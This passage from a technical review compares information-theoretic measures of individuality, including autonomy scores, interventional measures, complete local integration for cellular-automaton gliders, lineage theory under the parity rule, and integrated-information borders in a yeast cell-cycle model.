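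Increasing the joint coupling γ makes organismal individuals disappear and colonial ones appear. Adding γ = 2 to a unit with α = 2 reduces A* from 0.87 to 0.19, because whether the unit keeps its state now depends on the environment. A* recovers only when the memory α is well above γ; with α = 4 and γ = 2, it is 0.93. Krakauer and colleagues also find that environmental determination becomes almost indistinguishable from colonial individuality when γ is high. In the γ = 2 row, A and nC are exactly equal because both consist entirely of synergy, so the scores cannot distinguish a colony from a whirlpool.

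They also report that γ reduces the system's entropy. When all three couplings are strong and equal, the unit becomes +1 only if it and the environment are both already +1. The random environment eventually becomes −1, the unit follows, and it then stays at −1 almost indefinitely. A unit that is nearly always in one state has almost no entropy, so all its scores approach zero even though it is almost maximally persistent.

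### Bigger systems never score lower

Suppose we move some variables D out of the environment and into the system, leaving R as the rest of the environment. The chain rule for mutual information gives the new scores:

new A* = I(S',D';S,D) = I(S';S) + I(S';D|S) + I(D';S,D|S') ≥ A*

new A = I(S',D';S,D|R) = I(S';S|R,D) + I(S',D';D|R) + I(D';S|R,D,S') ≥ A

In each line the first term on the right is the old score, since the old environment was R and D together. The other terms are mutual informations, which cannot be negative, so neither score can fall.

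Adding a coin to a cat raises the cat's A* and A by one bit each if the coin has been lying on a shelf and was equally likely to have either side up. Adding the shelf, the room and the town never lowers these scores, and no candidate can score higher on them than the universe as a whole. The environmental score nC can rise or fall, because it loses the influence of D on S, which is now internal, but gains any influence of R on D. For the universe, nC is zero because nothing remains outside.

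The 2014 preprint proposed finding an individual's border by enlarging the system until further additions no longer improved the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues suggested that including a second animal's limbs would be unlikely to help predict the first animal. Even if they are right, A* would rise, because it also counts how well the limbs predict themselves. The 2020 paper still recommends looking for the point where enlargement stops bringing gains, but Krakauer and colleagues now concede that the scores cannot locate precise borders without some penalty on system size.

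They do not specify the penalty, and the simplest choice, a fixed amount for each binary variable in the system, fails. If the amount is less than one bit, adding every coin on every shelf improves the system's score, because each coin adds a full bit to A*. If it is one bit or more, no system's A* exceeds its total penalty, because A* cannot exceed the number of binary variables. A per-variable penalty that rose with the system's size would keep the system finite, but it would not by itself favor the cat's liver over the coin. The definition also needs something that rewards variables for belonging together, because A* does not.

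Even with a suitable cost, someone would have to search through the candidates. There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a non-empty system and a non-empty environment, which is about a million for 20 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. Krakauer and colleagues leave a search algorithm to future work. The time step also has to be right, because the unit with α = 2 has an A* of 0.87 bit over one step but only about 0.0005 bit over a hundred. Doubrovinski (2026) points out in *Individuality from information and intervention*, a preprint written largely by an AI system, that each candidate is a fixed set of variables. A flame moving along a fuse would therefore need variables that move with it.

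None of this separates living things from other persisting structures. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that homeostasis (monitoring one's internal state and correcting deviations) does, but they list it as a further requirement, and none of their three scores measures it. Ramstead, Beck's co-author, similarly told Quanta Magazine that the theory needs something to distinguish organisms from hurricanes. He thinks it is missing an account of how an organism maintains its own boundary.

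### Correlation and propagation

Bourrat (2024) argues in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality* that the scores do not match the definition they are supposed to formalise. If an individual propagates information, its earlier states must help cause its later ones. A system that the environment rebuilds at every step, without any contribution from its previous state, is only "a reconstructed entity". Such a system, like the copying unit in a persistent environment, can still have a high A* because the environment is a common cause of its successive states.

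Bourrat also rejects nC, but for a different reason. nC concerns the environment's effect on the system, whereas individuality concerns the system's relation to its own future. A low nC isn't evidence of individuality either, because a system may be insensitive to its surroundings even if its present state is a poor predictor of its future.

As a replacement he proposes

Â = I(S';Ŝ),

where the hat again marks a variable set by hand. The experimenter must choose how often to use each state, and Bourrat allows several choices, such as using all states equally often or as often as they occur naturally. Where an experiment is impossible, one can sometimes calculate its result from observations by adjusting for common causes. In the model of Krakauer and colleagues the only common cause to adjust for is E, and Bourrat concludes that Â is equal to A there. He adds that the equality does not hold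 in general, and gives a more complicated network in which it breaks down.

It already fails in the original model. The adjustment formula is

P(s'|ŝ) = Σ P(e) P(s'|s,e),

with the sum running over e. For the XOR bit in a random environment, setting S to 0 gives S' = 0 if the coin shows 0 and S' = 1 if it shows 1. Setting S to 1 gives the opposite results. Averaged over the coin, S' is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the experimenter does, so Â is zero, but A is one bit.

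The mistake is in the order of two operations. Both A and the adjustment formula take account of E, but A measures the information separately for each value of E and then averages the amounts. The adjustment formula averages the predictions first, so opposite predictions cancel before Â measures the information. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (Yang, Pan and Zhang, 2025) defines the system's own causal contribution with the same kind of average, and that contribution is also zero for an XOR.

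The information flow of Ay and Polani, from the previous section, can instead hold the environment at each of its values in turn. Three one-bit systems show how the four measures differ:

| System | A* | A | Â, averaging over E | Flow with E held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR bit, random environment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched copier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-maintaining bit that its environment copies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

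So Â can be higher or lower than A. The last case can also occur with noise. In the two-unit model, if the system has α = 2 and the environment copies it with a coupling of 2, Â is 0.87 bit and A is 0.17 bit. In a random environment, where nothing confounds the system's present state with its next one, Â equals A*, which Bourrat had rejected in favour of A, provided the experimenter uses each state as often as it occurs naturally.

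His main point still holds after this correction, since the matched copier scores zero under either kind of intervention. The choice of intervention does matter for colonies. Krakauer and colleagues introduced A to detect systems whose future depends jointly on themselves and their surroundings, and averaging over the surroundings can hide that dependence. Holding the environment fixed looks like the better choice if colonies are to count as individuals, but, as Bertschinger and colleagues recognised, an XOR bit and its environment then each get full credit for the same bit.

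### Two tests for a new level of individual

Bourrat applies his measure to evolutionary transitions in individuality, in which individuals at one level combine to form individuals at a higher one, as when single cells formed animals and insects formed colonies. Natural selection needs variation, heredity and differences in fitness, but we can check for these conditions only if we know what the units are. A measure of individuality might identify those units.

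The transitions he considers begin with what Black, Bourrat and Rainey called ecological scaffolding in 2020, in which some feature of the environment holds the lower-level individuals together. For example, cells might live in small, separate pools, so that each pool contains a group with its own history. If the pools merged at this stage, the groups would disappear. Later the groups evolve ways of holding themselves together and no longer need the pools.

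Let S₁ be an established individual, such as a cell before the transition, and let S₂ be a candidate that includes S₁ and part of its former environment. Bourrat's first criterion is that

Â(S₂) / H(Ŝ₂) ≥ Â(S₁) / H(Ŝ₁),

with the right-hand side measured before the transition. Dividing by entropy prevents the group from scoring higher just because it has more possible states. It also allows a system with very few states to score highly, so Bourrat suggests that the observer require some minimum entropy.

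A group that still depends on its scaffold might meet the first criterion, so the second requires the variance of Â(S₂) to be low when an experimenter changes the environment. If the group carries its information forward with or without the pools, it now does what the scaffold did, and Bourrat counts it as a new level of individual.

The two criteria distinguish a group that a pool holds together from one that holds itself together. But the result will depend on which environments the experimenter tries. For example, no animal propagates much information in boiling water. The ambiguity about averaging also affects the criteria. For the XOR bit, Â is one bit at either fixed value of E, so its variance is zero and it passes the second test. Yet the averaged Â in the first test is zero.

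An unplugged memory card passes both of Bourrat's tests. It stays in whatever state the experimenter gives it, so the ratio in the first test is 1, the maximum. Ordinary changes in its surroundings don't affect this, and it has far too many possible states for a minimum entropy requirement to exclude it. Bourrat intends his criteria for populations where a transition is already plausible, which doesn't include memory cards, but nothing the criteria add would exclude passive storage in general.

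He also admits that his measure cannot distinguish a complete individual from part of one, such as a tissue or half an organism. He suggests that accepting only the coarsest description that maximizes Â might fix this, but he leaves the details to future work. It is hard to see how this rule would exclude objects outside the organism, because adding an independent coin on a shelf raises Â by one bit, just as it raises A*. Dividing by entropy does not help either, because half a memory card has the same ratio as a whole one.

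### Applications since 2020

Few studies have applied these scores to real data. When the theory appeared, Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers were "nowhere close" to useful algorithms. The article's closest example to an application concerned rangeomorphs, frond-shaped animals that lived more than half a billion years ago and whose fossils might represent single organisms or colonies. The palaeontologist Jennifer Hoyal Cuthill saw signs of both organismal individuality and environmental determination in how they grew. But she used the theory's vocabulary to interpret the fossils and did not calculate A* or nC.

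Part of the difficulty is probably the amount of data required. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) notes that the scores need joint probabilities for the states of system and environment over time, from repeated observations or a long enough record. If the system and environment each have ten binary variables, there are about a billion combinations of their present states and the system's next state.

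Yang and colleagues come closest to a biological application, but they use a different score and models instead of measurements. They object that mutual information depends on how a system started and how long it was observed, whereas the ability to respond to an environment should be a property of the mechanism. So they set system and environment to every combination of states equally often, and define "flexibility" as the information the two give together minus what each gives alone. By the identities above, this is A − A* calculated under intervention, which is the negative of the quantity that Krakauer and colleagues associate with inherited knowledge of the environment.

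They first tested the score on the 256 elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that each update from their own state and their two neighbours'. On average, flexibility rose from the rules that settle down quickly to those with complex behaviour. Mutual information followed a similar trend but, for some rules, varied a good deal with the starting pattern, which supports their objection. They then tested 63 expert-built models of gene regulation in animals, plants, fungi and bacteria. Each model has between 5 and 67 nodes, and every gene is either on or off. Among groups of three genes, feedback loops had the highest flexibility, which fits biologists' knowledge that such loops often help a cell compensate for changes.

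Yang and colleagues motivate the score by contrasting a snowflake, which organises itself but melts when the air warms, with a living thing, which would try to avoid the warmth. Flexibility does rule out the stored bit, which scores zero because its environment doesn't affect it. But the XOR bit scores one bit, the highest score available to a binary system, even though it does nothing to preserve itself and loses its previous state every time the coin lands on 1.

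## Gliders and copied patterns in cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together by the same rule, each according to its own state and the states of nearby cells. In John Conway's Game of Life, every cell is black or white and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gives the rule that a cell with two black neighbours keeps its colour, a cell with three becomes black, and every other cell becomes white.

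A glider is a pattern of five black cells that recovers its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The cells only change colour, so the glider moves by changing which cells compose it. After eight steps, the three-by-three square that first held it is entirely white. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer uses gliders as a toy model of "minimal persistent individuals". He starts from random boards and uses the processes that create, preserve and destroy gliders to explain how their density changes over time.

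Scores such as A* need a fixed set of variables, but no fixed set is the glider, because the glider moves across the board. Suppose a single glider is equally likely to be anywhere on a board of a million cells. A fixed three-by-three square is nearly always white, so its entropy is less than 0.001 bit, and none of its autonomy scores can be higher than that. If the square moves with the glider, the pattern inside it cycles through four shapes in a fixed order. An observer who doesn't know which shape came first has two bits of uncertainty about the present shape. The present shape determines the next one, so A* is two bits.

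A square can follow the glider only if something specifies where the glider is. Biehl's *Gliders and similar phenomena in (categorical) systems theory* explains why no function can take the whole board and return the glider's current state. A board can contain two gliders, one of which already has the place and shape that the other will have seventeen steps later. The function would then have to return two different states for what looks like the same glider. So no permanent division of the board into glider and environment can work, and the division would in any case have to appear and disappear with the glider.

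In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on gliders and on the tessellation automaton that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974. The automaton illustrates autopoiesis, in which a system produces its own components. A catalyst turns particles of substrate into links, which join into a closed chain around the catalyst. When links decay, new ones formed inside the chain can fill the gaps. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) notes that the distinction between inside and outside arises from the chemical rules alone, but adds that it is in the eyes of the observer.

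The artificial cell raises both problems that Bertschinger and colleagues wanted to explore, which are where its border lies and whether to credit an effect to the inside or the outside. If the system is defined as a list of particles, its membership changes whenever a link decays. If it is defined as a region of the grid, any substrate that drifts in becomes part of it. It is also unclear which side is responsible for a new link, since the link needs both a catalyst from inside and substrate from outside. The same kind of synergy made the measure fail on the XOR bit.

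### Patterns whose parts make each other likely

Several methods identify structures in an automaton at each time step separately and then match them across time steps. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, points out that this often works but usually fails when similar structures collide. If two gliders meet and one comes out, the methods do not determine which of the two it is. He finds the same problem in Friston's (2013) Markov-blanket account of a living organism.

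In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani use a thought experiment about a model of the whole biosphere to argue that a better representation must allow for metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation. An organism exchanges its material, moves about, and could have had a different history. They therefore look for entities among patterns that extend over both space and time. Such a pattern lists the states of particular cells at particular steps, for example "cell 4 is black at step 1 and cell 5 is black at step 2", so a moving object is no harder to describe than a stationary one.

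Let x be a pattern with probability P(x), and let π be a way of dividing it into two or more parts x_b. The specific local integration of x under that division is

SLI(x, π) = log₂ [ P(x) / Π P(x_b) ],

where the product runs over the parts. It is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Complete local integration, written ι, is the lowest value that any division gives:

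ι(x) = min SLI(x, π), taken over all π.

A pattern is an entity if ι(x) is greater than zero, which means that however the pattern is divided, it is more probable than the product of its parts' probabilities. Biehl motivates this definition by arguing that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so finding one part of an organism makes it more likely that the rest is there too.

One of the small systems in his thesis consists of two independent bits that never change. Each bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we follow both for three steps. The pattern in which the first bit is 1 throughout has probability 1/2. If we separate one step from the other two, each part also has probability 1/2, their product is 1/4, and the integration is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If we separate all three steps, the product is 1/8 and the integration is 2 bits. The lowest value is 1 bit, so the history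 of a single bit is an entity.

The pattern in which both bits are 1 throughout has probability 1/4. Each single-bit history has probability 1/2, so their product is also 1/4, the integration is zero, and the pair is not an entity. This is an advance on A*, which rises by a full bit whenever we add an independent coin to a cat. Under complete local integration, the cat and coin together are not an entity, because one of the possible cuts separates the coin from the cat, and the integration across that cut is zero.

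The criterion can also identify patterns that move. Suppose every cell in a row of random bits copies its left-hand neighbour at each step. The values of one cell at two successive steps are independent, so the pattern they form has zero integration. A black cell at one step and a black cell one place to the right at the next step have a joint probability of 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4, so this moving pattern is an entity with 1 bit of integration.

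Biehl proves that entities can also be found by dividing up the whole history of a system. The entities are the parts of any division that has lower integration than every finer division of it. In the example of two constant bits, the division into two single-bit histories has zero integration and any further division raises it, so the two single-bit histories are entities.

The search takes a lot of computation because a glider's five black cells over four steps make a pattern of 20 cells, which has about 52 trillion divisions. Checking only the divisions into two parts is not enough, because a division into more parts can have a lower value. Biehl and his co-authors report preliminary results for a small Game of Life, and Biehl concedes that the method is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations.

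The criterion also includes things that merely persist. The history of a stored bit is an entity, as the example shows, and Biehl mentions that soap bubbles meet the criterion without being agents. He regards an agent as an entity that also perceives, acts and pursues goals, so he needs further criteria to identify agents.

### Perception and action without a fixed boundary

In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani note that an automaton's rule determines everything that happens in it, so no pattern can cause anything beyond what the rule already brings about. They therefore define an action as an event that could not be predicted from the surroundings. An entity acts at a given step if a different entity could have occupied the same cells, in exactly the same surroundings, and differed from it at the next step.

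When system and environment are fixed sets of variables, this is possible exactly when H(S'|E) > 0, meaning that the environment's present state does not determine the system's next state. Bertschinger and colleagues had included a version of this condition in their account of autonomy. Biehl and Polani's version also covers entities that differ in which cells they occupy next, as well as in the states of those cells.

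The condition for action is weak. A stored 1 acts at every step, because a stored 0 could have been in the same place and would have stayed 0. A glider heading south-east also acts, if we count its whole three-by-three square as the entity, because a glider heading north-west could have filled the same square on the same white board. Even a random coin flip meets the condition. Biehl and Polani find this unintuitive, but they leave it to the definition of entities, or to a later account of goals, to exclude random events.

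To define perception, they take all the entities that share a given entity's past up to the present step. Surroundings that give each continuation the same probability then count as the same perception. With a fixed system and environment, this reduces to the usual definition of a sensor state. For gliders, it resembles the analysis in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, where Beer enumerates a glider's reaction to every perturbation it can receive from its immediate surroundings.

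The definition gives a unique answer only if no two entities in the same history share a past and then differ. Complete local integration does not guarantee this. In the two-bit system, the first two steps of a bit's history form an entity, and so do the first three. They share a past and always occur together, but one stops a step earlier. The observer then has to choose which entities to compare, and the perceptions depend on that choice.

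### Lineages in a single run

Calculating complete local integration requires the probability of every pattern, and therefore an assumption about how likely each starting board is. Doubrovinski's preprint, dated 24 November 2026, avoids this assumption by measuring program length instead of entropy. K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. A short program can print a thousand zeros, but a typical record of a thousand coin flips needs a program of about a thousand bits. Program length is a property of a single string, so the theory can be applied to a single run of an automaton. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, wrote most of the preprint and proved its results, which is a reason to check the proofs. The main ones are short enough to follow.

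The basic object is a lineage, a sequence of windows (finite sets of cells), one for each time step. A lineage must meet two conditions, both relative to a threshold of k bits. The first is continuity, which requires that a program of at most k bits, given the rule and the time, can produce each window's content from the previous window's content, and vice versa.

The second condition is that every window transmits to all later windows in the lineage. To test this, an experimenter overwrites the earlier window with new content, changes nothing else and runs the automaton. The window transmits if, for at least three quarters of all possible contents, one can recover the new content from the later window with at most k extra bits. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later window, which rules out a window assembled from whichever scattered cells the information reached.

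Separation is roughly the opposite of transmission. One window is separated from another if, for at least three quarters of the possible contents, the later window carries at most k bits about what the experimenter wrote. Both tests are closely related to Ay and Polani's information flow with the environment held fixed. Up to small constants, a count of how many different contents lead to the same result can replace the program lengths in both tests.

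Continuity alone would locate very little. If a run starts from a simple pattern, a short program can reproduce every part of it, so even a window drifting through empty space stays under the continuity threshold. If the starting pattern is random, a sequence of windows that stays under the threshold cannot leave the pattern quickly. With a thousand random bits and a threshold of ten, it takes roughly a hundred steps to reach empty space. A glider on an otherwise empty board is a very simple pattern, so only the intervention test could distinguish it from the empty space around it.

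### Telling exact copies apart

To find out whether an object and its exact copy are two independent things, we have to intervene by changing one and watching the other. No measure of content can show whether they are independent, because their contents are identical.

Doubrovinski uses two automata to prove that analyzing an automaton's record cannot always reveal whether two copies of a pattern are separated. Each cell contains two bits. The same string is written in the first bits at two places, and all the second bits are zero. One rule changes nothing, while the other keeps the first bits in place and moves the second bits one cell to the right at every step. As long as the second bits are all zero, the two automata produce exactly the same record. But if an experimenter writes something into the second bits of the left-hand copy, it stays there under the first rule and reaches the right-hand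 copy under the second. The copies are therefore separated only under the first rule.

Recording which interventions make a difference is not enough to identify a lineage either. Suppose each cell in one automaton contains eight bits and passes them all to its right-hand neighbour. In a second automaton, each cell passes on only one bit, which is 1 if an odd number of its eight bits are 1. A pattern that uses only the first bit of each cell moves identically in both, as does the set of places that an intervention can affect. But all eight bits of a change survive in the first automaton, and only one survives in the second. For thresholds below about seven bits per cell, only the first automaton therefore has a lineage.

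Doubrovinski's account treats the ship of Theseus as an individual that divides, like a cell. A carpenter replaces the ship's planks one by one and keeps the old ones, and somebody later builds a second ship from them. On this account there is one individual at first, because changes to the original ship carry over to both later ships. Once the second ship is built, a change to either ship no longer reaches the other, so there are two individuals, and there is no further fact about which one is the original.

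This verdict depends on how the carpenter works. If every new plank is a standard one, a notch in an old plank ends up only in the reassembled ship. Once enough planks have been replaced, the repaired ship no longer transmits the original's details, and its lineage breaks even though each replacement changed very little. If the carpenter copies each old plank, including its notches, the lineage continues. This fits organisms in one respect, since a cell that replaces its molecules also copies its DNA. But a body that heals a cut loses the record of the cut, and under the theory that loss counts against the body's continuity.

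### One square becomes four

Doubrovinski's main theorem concerns the parity rule, usually credited to Edward Fredkin. Each cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are 1, and 0 otherwise. The run starts with an arbitrary pattern, called the parent, in a square of side q on an otherwise empty board.

Suppose four windows of the same size leave the parent to the north, south, east and west, each at one cell per step, the fastest any influence can travel. The outermost column of the eastern window can therefore receive influence only along straight lines from the parent's outermost column, and it is an exact copy of that column. The next column in is a copy of its counterpart plus some contributions from the outermost column, which can be subtracted because that column is already known. Continuing inwards recovers the whole parent, so each window transmits everything that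 was in the parent.

The windows also move apart so quickly that, from step q onwards, a change in one can never reach another. By then the parent has become four separated individuals, which for a parent of side 10 happens by step 10. At step 16 and every later power of two, each window contains an exact copy of the parent. At other steps the contents may be scrambled but are still recoverable. The result holds for every threshold from a small constant up to about q² bits, or 100 bits in this example. Doubrovinski treats the width of that range as a degree of individuality.

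The theorem concerns four windows chosen in advance. To find descendants without choosing windows first, Doubrovinski searches for the smallest connected windows to which the parent transmits. If the windows didn't have to be connected, half of the eastern window combined with half of the western one would count as a descendant, since it has the right size and completely determines the parent. At sufficiently large powers of two, every window the search finds overlaps exactly one of the four.

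Between those times, the results are less regular. Doubrovinski's preprint counts the four-by-four squares that determine a parent of side 4. There are four at ten of the twelve times tested, but sixteen at steps 12 and 20. At step 12, for example, the board consists of four shifted copies of the board at step 4, each containing four such squares. It remains a conjecture that the search would always yield four individuals.

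### A boundary tested by disturbing it

The parity rule copies every pattern, including a blank square, so the genealogy does not show which squares were worth following. Doubrovinski adds a condition called autonomy. A window is autonomous if anything an experimenter writes in it reaches some later connected window almost in full, while anything written in a surrounding collar of cells contributes at most k bits to that later window. He calls this an interventional analogue of a boundary or Markov blanket. The condition should avoid the trouble Pearson had with the flow across a spot's edge, because setting the collar by hand cannot create a dependence the way conditioning on a joint effect does.

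Under the parity rule, autonomy does not single out any pattern as an individual. The rule depends only on whether a sum of cells is odd or even, so a change has the same effect whatever was on the board before. If the parent's window is autonomous, so is every other window of the same shape, whatever it contains. Similarly, Pearson's simulation produced Markov blankets around empty discs.

Even this shared autonomy is intermittent. With a 4-by-4 window and a collar one cell wide, the collar contributes nothing to the eastern window at steps 8, 16, 24 and 32, but 12 bits at step 15. With a collar two cells wide, the contribution reaches 16 bits at some steps, the most the window can hold.

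For autonomy to favour some windows over others, the automaton needs boundaries, and Doubrovinski explains why two easy ways of adding them fail. If the membrane is a particular state of ordinary cells, an experimenter who overwrites the window will almost certainly overwrite parts of the membrane too, and open it. If the membrane is built into the rule, as cells that never change and never affect anything, it cannot break. But then the enclosed region is disconnected from the rest, which is clear from the rule without measuring information. The remaining option is a membrane that consists of ordinary states and repairs itself after a disturbance.

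No one has yet constructed an automaton in which such membranes provably mark out the autonomous windows, and Doubrovinski lists this as an open problem. The tessellation automaton is an obvious candidate because its chain of links can break and close again, but its particles move at random and the theory covers only deterministic rules. Repair also conflicts somewhat with transmission. A membrane that returns to the same state after many different disturbances erases any record of which one occurred, whereas the window has to preserve nearly everything written in it. The two requirements seem compatible only if the membrane lies in the collar or contains very little information compared with the interior.

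### A provisional comparison

Doubrovinski compares his theory with four other approaches. Earlier sections covered two of them, Krakauer and colleagues' averages over many runs and Ay and Polani's information flow. The third is version 3.0 of integrated information theory, which draws borders around irreducible causal wholes. The fourth is Beer's analysis of a glider as a self-producing (autopoietic) system in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004).

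| Condition | Doubrovinski | Krakauer and colleagues | Ay and Polani | Integrated information 3.0 | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes exact copies | yes | ? | yes | yes | ? |
| Follows an object whose content changes | yes | no | n/a | no | yes |
| Represents division and merging | yes | no | n/a | no | ? |
| Does not depend on how one encodes the system | yes | partly | partly | partly | ? |
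| Uses both information and intervention | yes | no | yes | yes | ? |
| Applies to a single run | yes | no | partly | partly | yes |
| Requires no region chosen in advance | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |

He describes the entries for the other approaches as provisional and says the table is not a ranking. The question marks indicate points that his reading did not settle. Two of the conditions do not apply to Ay and Polani, because they offer a measure, not a theory of individuality. His own column also needs some caution, because he designed the theory to meet these seven conditions and a few of its entries carry qualifications. For instance, the choice of encoding can change the result by an unknown constant number of bits, and the second row holds only for objects that carry their details forward, which excludes the ship with standard planks. None of the seven conditions requires a criterion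 to exclude a stored bit. Such a bit never changes and keeps whatever an experimenter writes in it, so a card full of them counts as a lineage.

### Whether a glider is an agent

A glider fits the definition of an entity better than that of a lineage. Suppose an experimenter overwrites its three-by-three square, which has 512 possible contents. All those with three or fewer black cells, a quarter of the total, die out or settle into a stationary square or a blinking bar, and many fuller ones do the same. A distant window on the glider's path is then white whichever of these the experimenter chose, so at least seven of the square's nine bits are lost. Strictly, the theory cannot classify so small an object, because the theory's unknown constants may be larger than nine bits. But size is not the only difficulty. A medium does well at transmission if it can carry any message, whereas a glider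 is a single message that survives only if it stays nearly intact.

Complete local integration suits gliders better because it concerns the pattern that occurs, not the patterns that could replace it. Under Biehl and Polani's definitions, a glider can also perceive and act. This falls short of agency because the actions need not serve any purpose, and Biehl and Polani say that a notion of goal-directedness for gliders is still missing. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies information measures of self-determination to the Game of Life. Self-determination does not imply a goal either, since a stored bit is highly self-determined but has no goal.

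If an agent's actions must depend on information about its surroundings and serve its own continuation, the glider meets at most the first condition. Its next shape depends on the cells around it, and some disturbances destroy it while others do not. But on a white board it keeps the same course whatever lies further ahead, even another glider that will destroy it. To show that it acts for its own continuation, one would have to find cases in which it responds differently to harmless and dangerous surroundings and survives because of the difference. None of the criteria in this section tests for that. The gap is even clearer with the parity rule. Its squares leave four exact copies of themselves, but the rule does the same for any pattern, and Doubrovinski says that one cannot tell from the genealogy whether the parent or the rule built the offspring.

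## Borders drawn by integrated information in a yeast cell-cycle network

The proteins that control cell division switch one another on and off in loops, so a change to one usually affects the rest. Integrated information theory uses this kind of mutual dependence to draw borders. A set of elements qualifies if it influences itself as a whole in a way that its separate parts would not, and where such sets overlap, only the one with the most integrated information counts. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory to explain consciousness, which it identifies with the causal structure of such a set, but we can judge its borders without accepting that claim.

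### Scoring a candidate set

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives the theory's measure for whole sets, φₛ. The calculation holds everything outside a candidate set S fixed at its present state, puts S into each of its possible states equally often, and records the state that follows. This gives p(x|s), the probability that S goes from its present state s to x, and p(x), the probability of x after a random start.

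The effect of s, written s⁺, is the next state x for which

p(x|s) log₂ [ p(x|s) / p(x) ]

is largest. The logarithm measures how much more likely x becomes because the set is in state s. The factor in front lowers the value if the outcome is uncertain. The theory chooses the cause of s, written s⁻, in much the same way from the possible earlier states, using Bayes' rule to work out how likely each of them is.

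The next step is to cut the set into parts. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *PyPhi*, the software that most of these studies use, explain that cutting a connection makes the sending element look like random noise to the receiving one, while the sender's other connections work normally. If p_θ stands for the probabilities after a cut θ, the losses are

effect: p(s⁺|s) log₂ [ p(s⁺|s) / p_θ(s⁺|s) ]

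cause: p(s⁻|s) log₂ [ p(s|s⁻) / p_θ(s|s⁻) ].

The smaller of these is the loss for that cut. Large cuts tend to cause greater losses than small ones, so Marshall and colleagues divide each loss by the number of connections the cut could sever. The cut with the lowest ratio is the set's weakest link, and φₛ is the loss from that cut before dividing by the number of connections.

### A loop and a one-way chain

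Suppose element A copies element B with a one-in-ten chance of error, while B copies A with a two-in-ten chance. Both are now 1. They will both be 1 at the next step with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.25 after a random start, and that is their most informative effect. There are three ways to cut the pair:

| Connection cut | Probability of (1,1) afterwards | Loss in bits | Loss per connection |
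|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| A to B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| both | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.55 |

The calculation for causes gives the same losses. The noisier connection, from A to B, is the weakest link, so φₛ is 0.49 bit.

Now let A take its value from a fresh coin flip, while B still copies A. Cutting the connection from A to B changes B's probabilities, but the theory also has to consider a cut from B to A. No connection runs in that direction, so this cut changes no probabilities, and both the loss and φₛ are zero. Marshall and colleagues introduced directional cuts because, if every cut had to sever both directions, an element that only received signals would look like part of the whole, although it contributes nothing to what the other elements do.

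By the same argument, the coin on the shelf is not part of the cat, which matches the result from complete local integration. The argument also implies that a memory card full of independent stored bits has a φₛ of zero as a whole.

A single element has no parts to separate, but it can have a connection to itself, and φₛ then measures what that connection contributes. A perfectly stored bit scores 1, the maximum for a binary element, so each stored bit on the card counts as an individual. The copier and the matched copier score 0, and the XOR bit scores 1. Ay and Polani's information flow, with the environment held fixed, gives these three the same scores and also gives passive storage the maximum score.

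### Keeping only the highest-scoring set

Many overlapping sets can have a positive φₛ. The theory's exclusion rule selects the set with the highest φₛ as a complex, discards every set that shares an element with it, and repeats the search among the rest. If overlapping sets tie for the highest φₛ, they exclude each other.

Marshall and colleagues demonstrate this with eight noisy elements. Five form a ring of strong connections with weaker connections across it, a sixth mostly follows its own previous state, and the last two mostly follow each other. Weak connections join the three groups. The search divides the elements into exactly these groups, with scores of 0.12 for the ring, 0.49 for the single element and 0.06 for the pair. When the ring is built up one element at a time, φₛ stays low for the first four, because there is always a cut that has little effect, and rises when the fifth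 closes the ring. Adding any element from outside the ring lowers it again.

The scores of Krakauer and colleagues could not do this, since A* and A never fall when a system grows. But the highest score in the example belongs to a single element that mostly keeps its own state, a noisy version of the stored bit. A high φₛ therefore does not mean that a complex is elaborate, and Marshall and colleagues say that a border depends only on which φₛ is the maximum.

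Exclusion also rules out the nested individuals that Krakauer and colleagues allow. If an animal has a higher score than its cells, the cells are not entities, and if one of its cells has the higher score, the animal is not. A slight change in the strength of a few connections can reverse the result. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* applies the rule to a workshop whose participants communicate so obsessively that the group's score exceeds theirs, in which case the group would count as an entity and its members would not. Biologists have good reasons to count both cells and animals, so this is a drawback, although the rule gives a definite answer where the information theory of individuality does not choose between levels.

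A complex also differs from a system with a Markov blanket. In the chain of three bits from the first section, the middle bit perfectly screens off the internal bit from the external one, but no two of the bits form a complex because every connection runs one way. The five-element ring is a complex, but each of its elements exchanges signals directly with all three elements outside it, so the ring has no inner elements for a blanket to shield.

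Integrated information requires causation in both directions, so a thermostat on its own scores zero. Its heater affects its switch only through the room, which is why it seemed to qualify as one of Friston's "strange" particles. But the theory holds the air temperature fixed when the room is outside the candidate set, leaving a one-way chain from sensor to heater. Only a set that includes the room can contain the whole causal loop.

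### The yeast cell cycle

In *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems*, Marshall, Kim and colleagues (2017) looked for causal borders in an existing model of fission yeast. The model contains nine proteins that regulate cell division, each either present (1) or absent (0). A present protein adds 1 to the input of each protein it activates and subtracts 1 from the input of each protein it inhibits. A protein is present at the next step if its total input is above its threshold and absent if it is below. If the total equals the threshold, the protein stays as it is.

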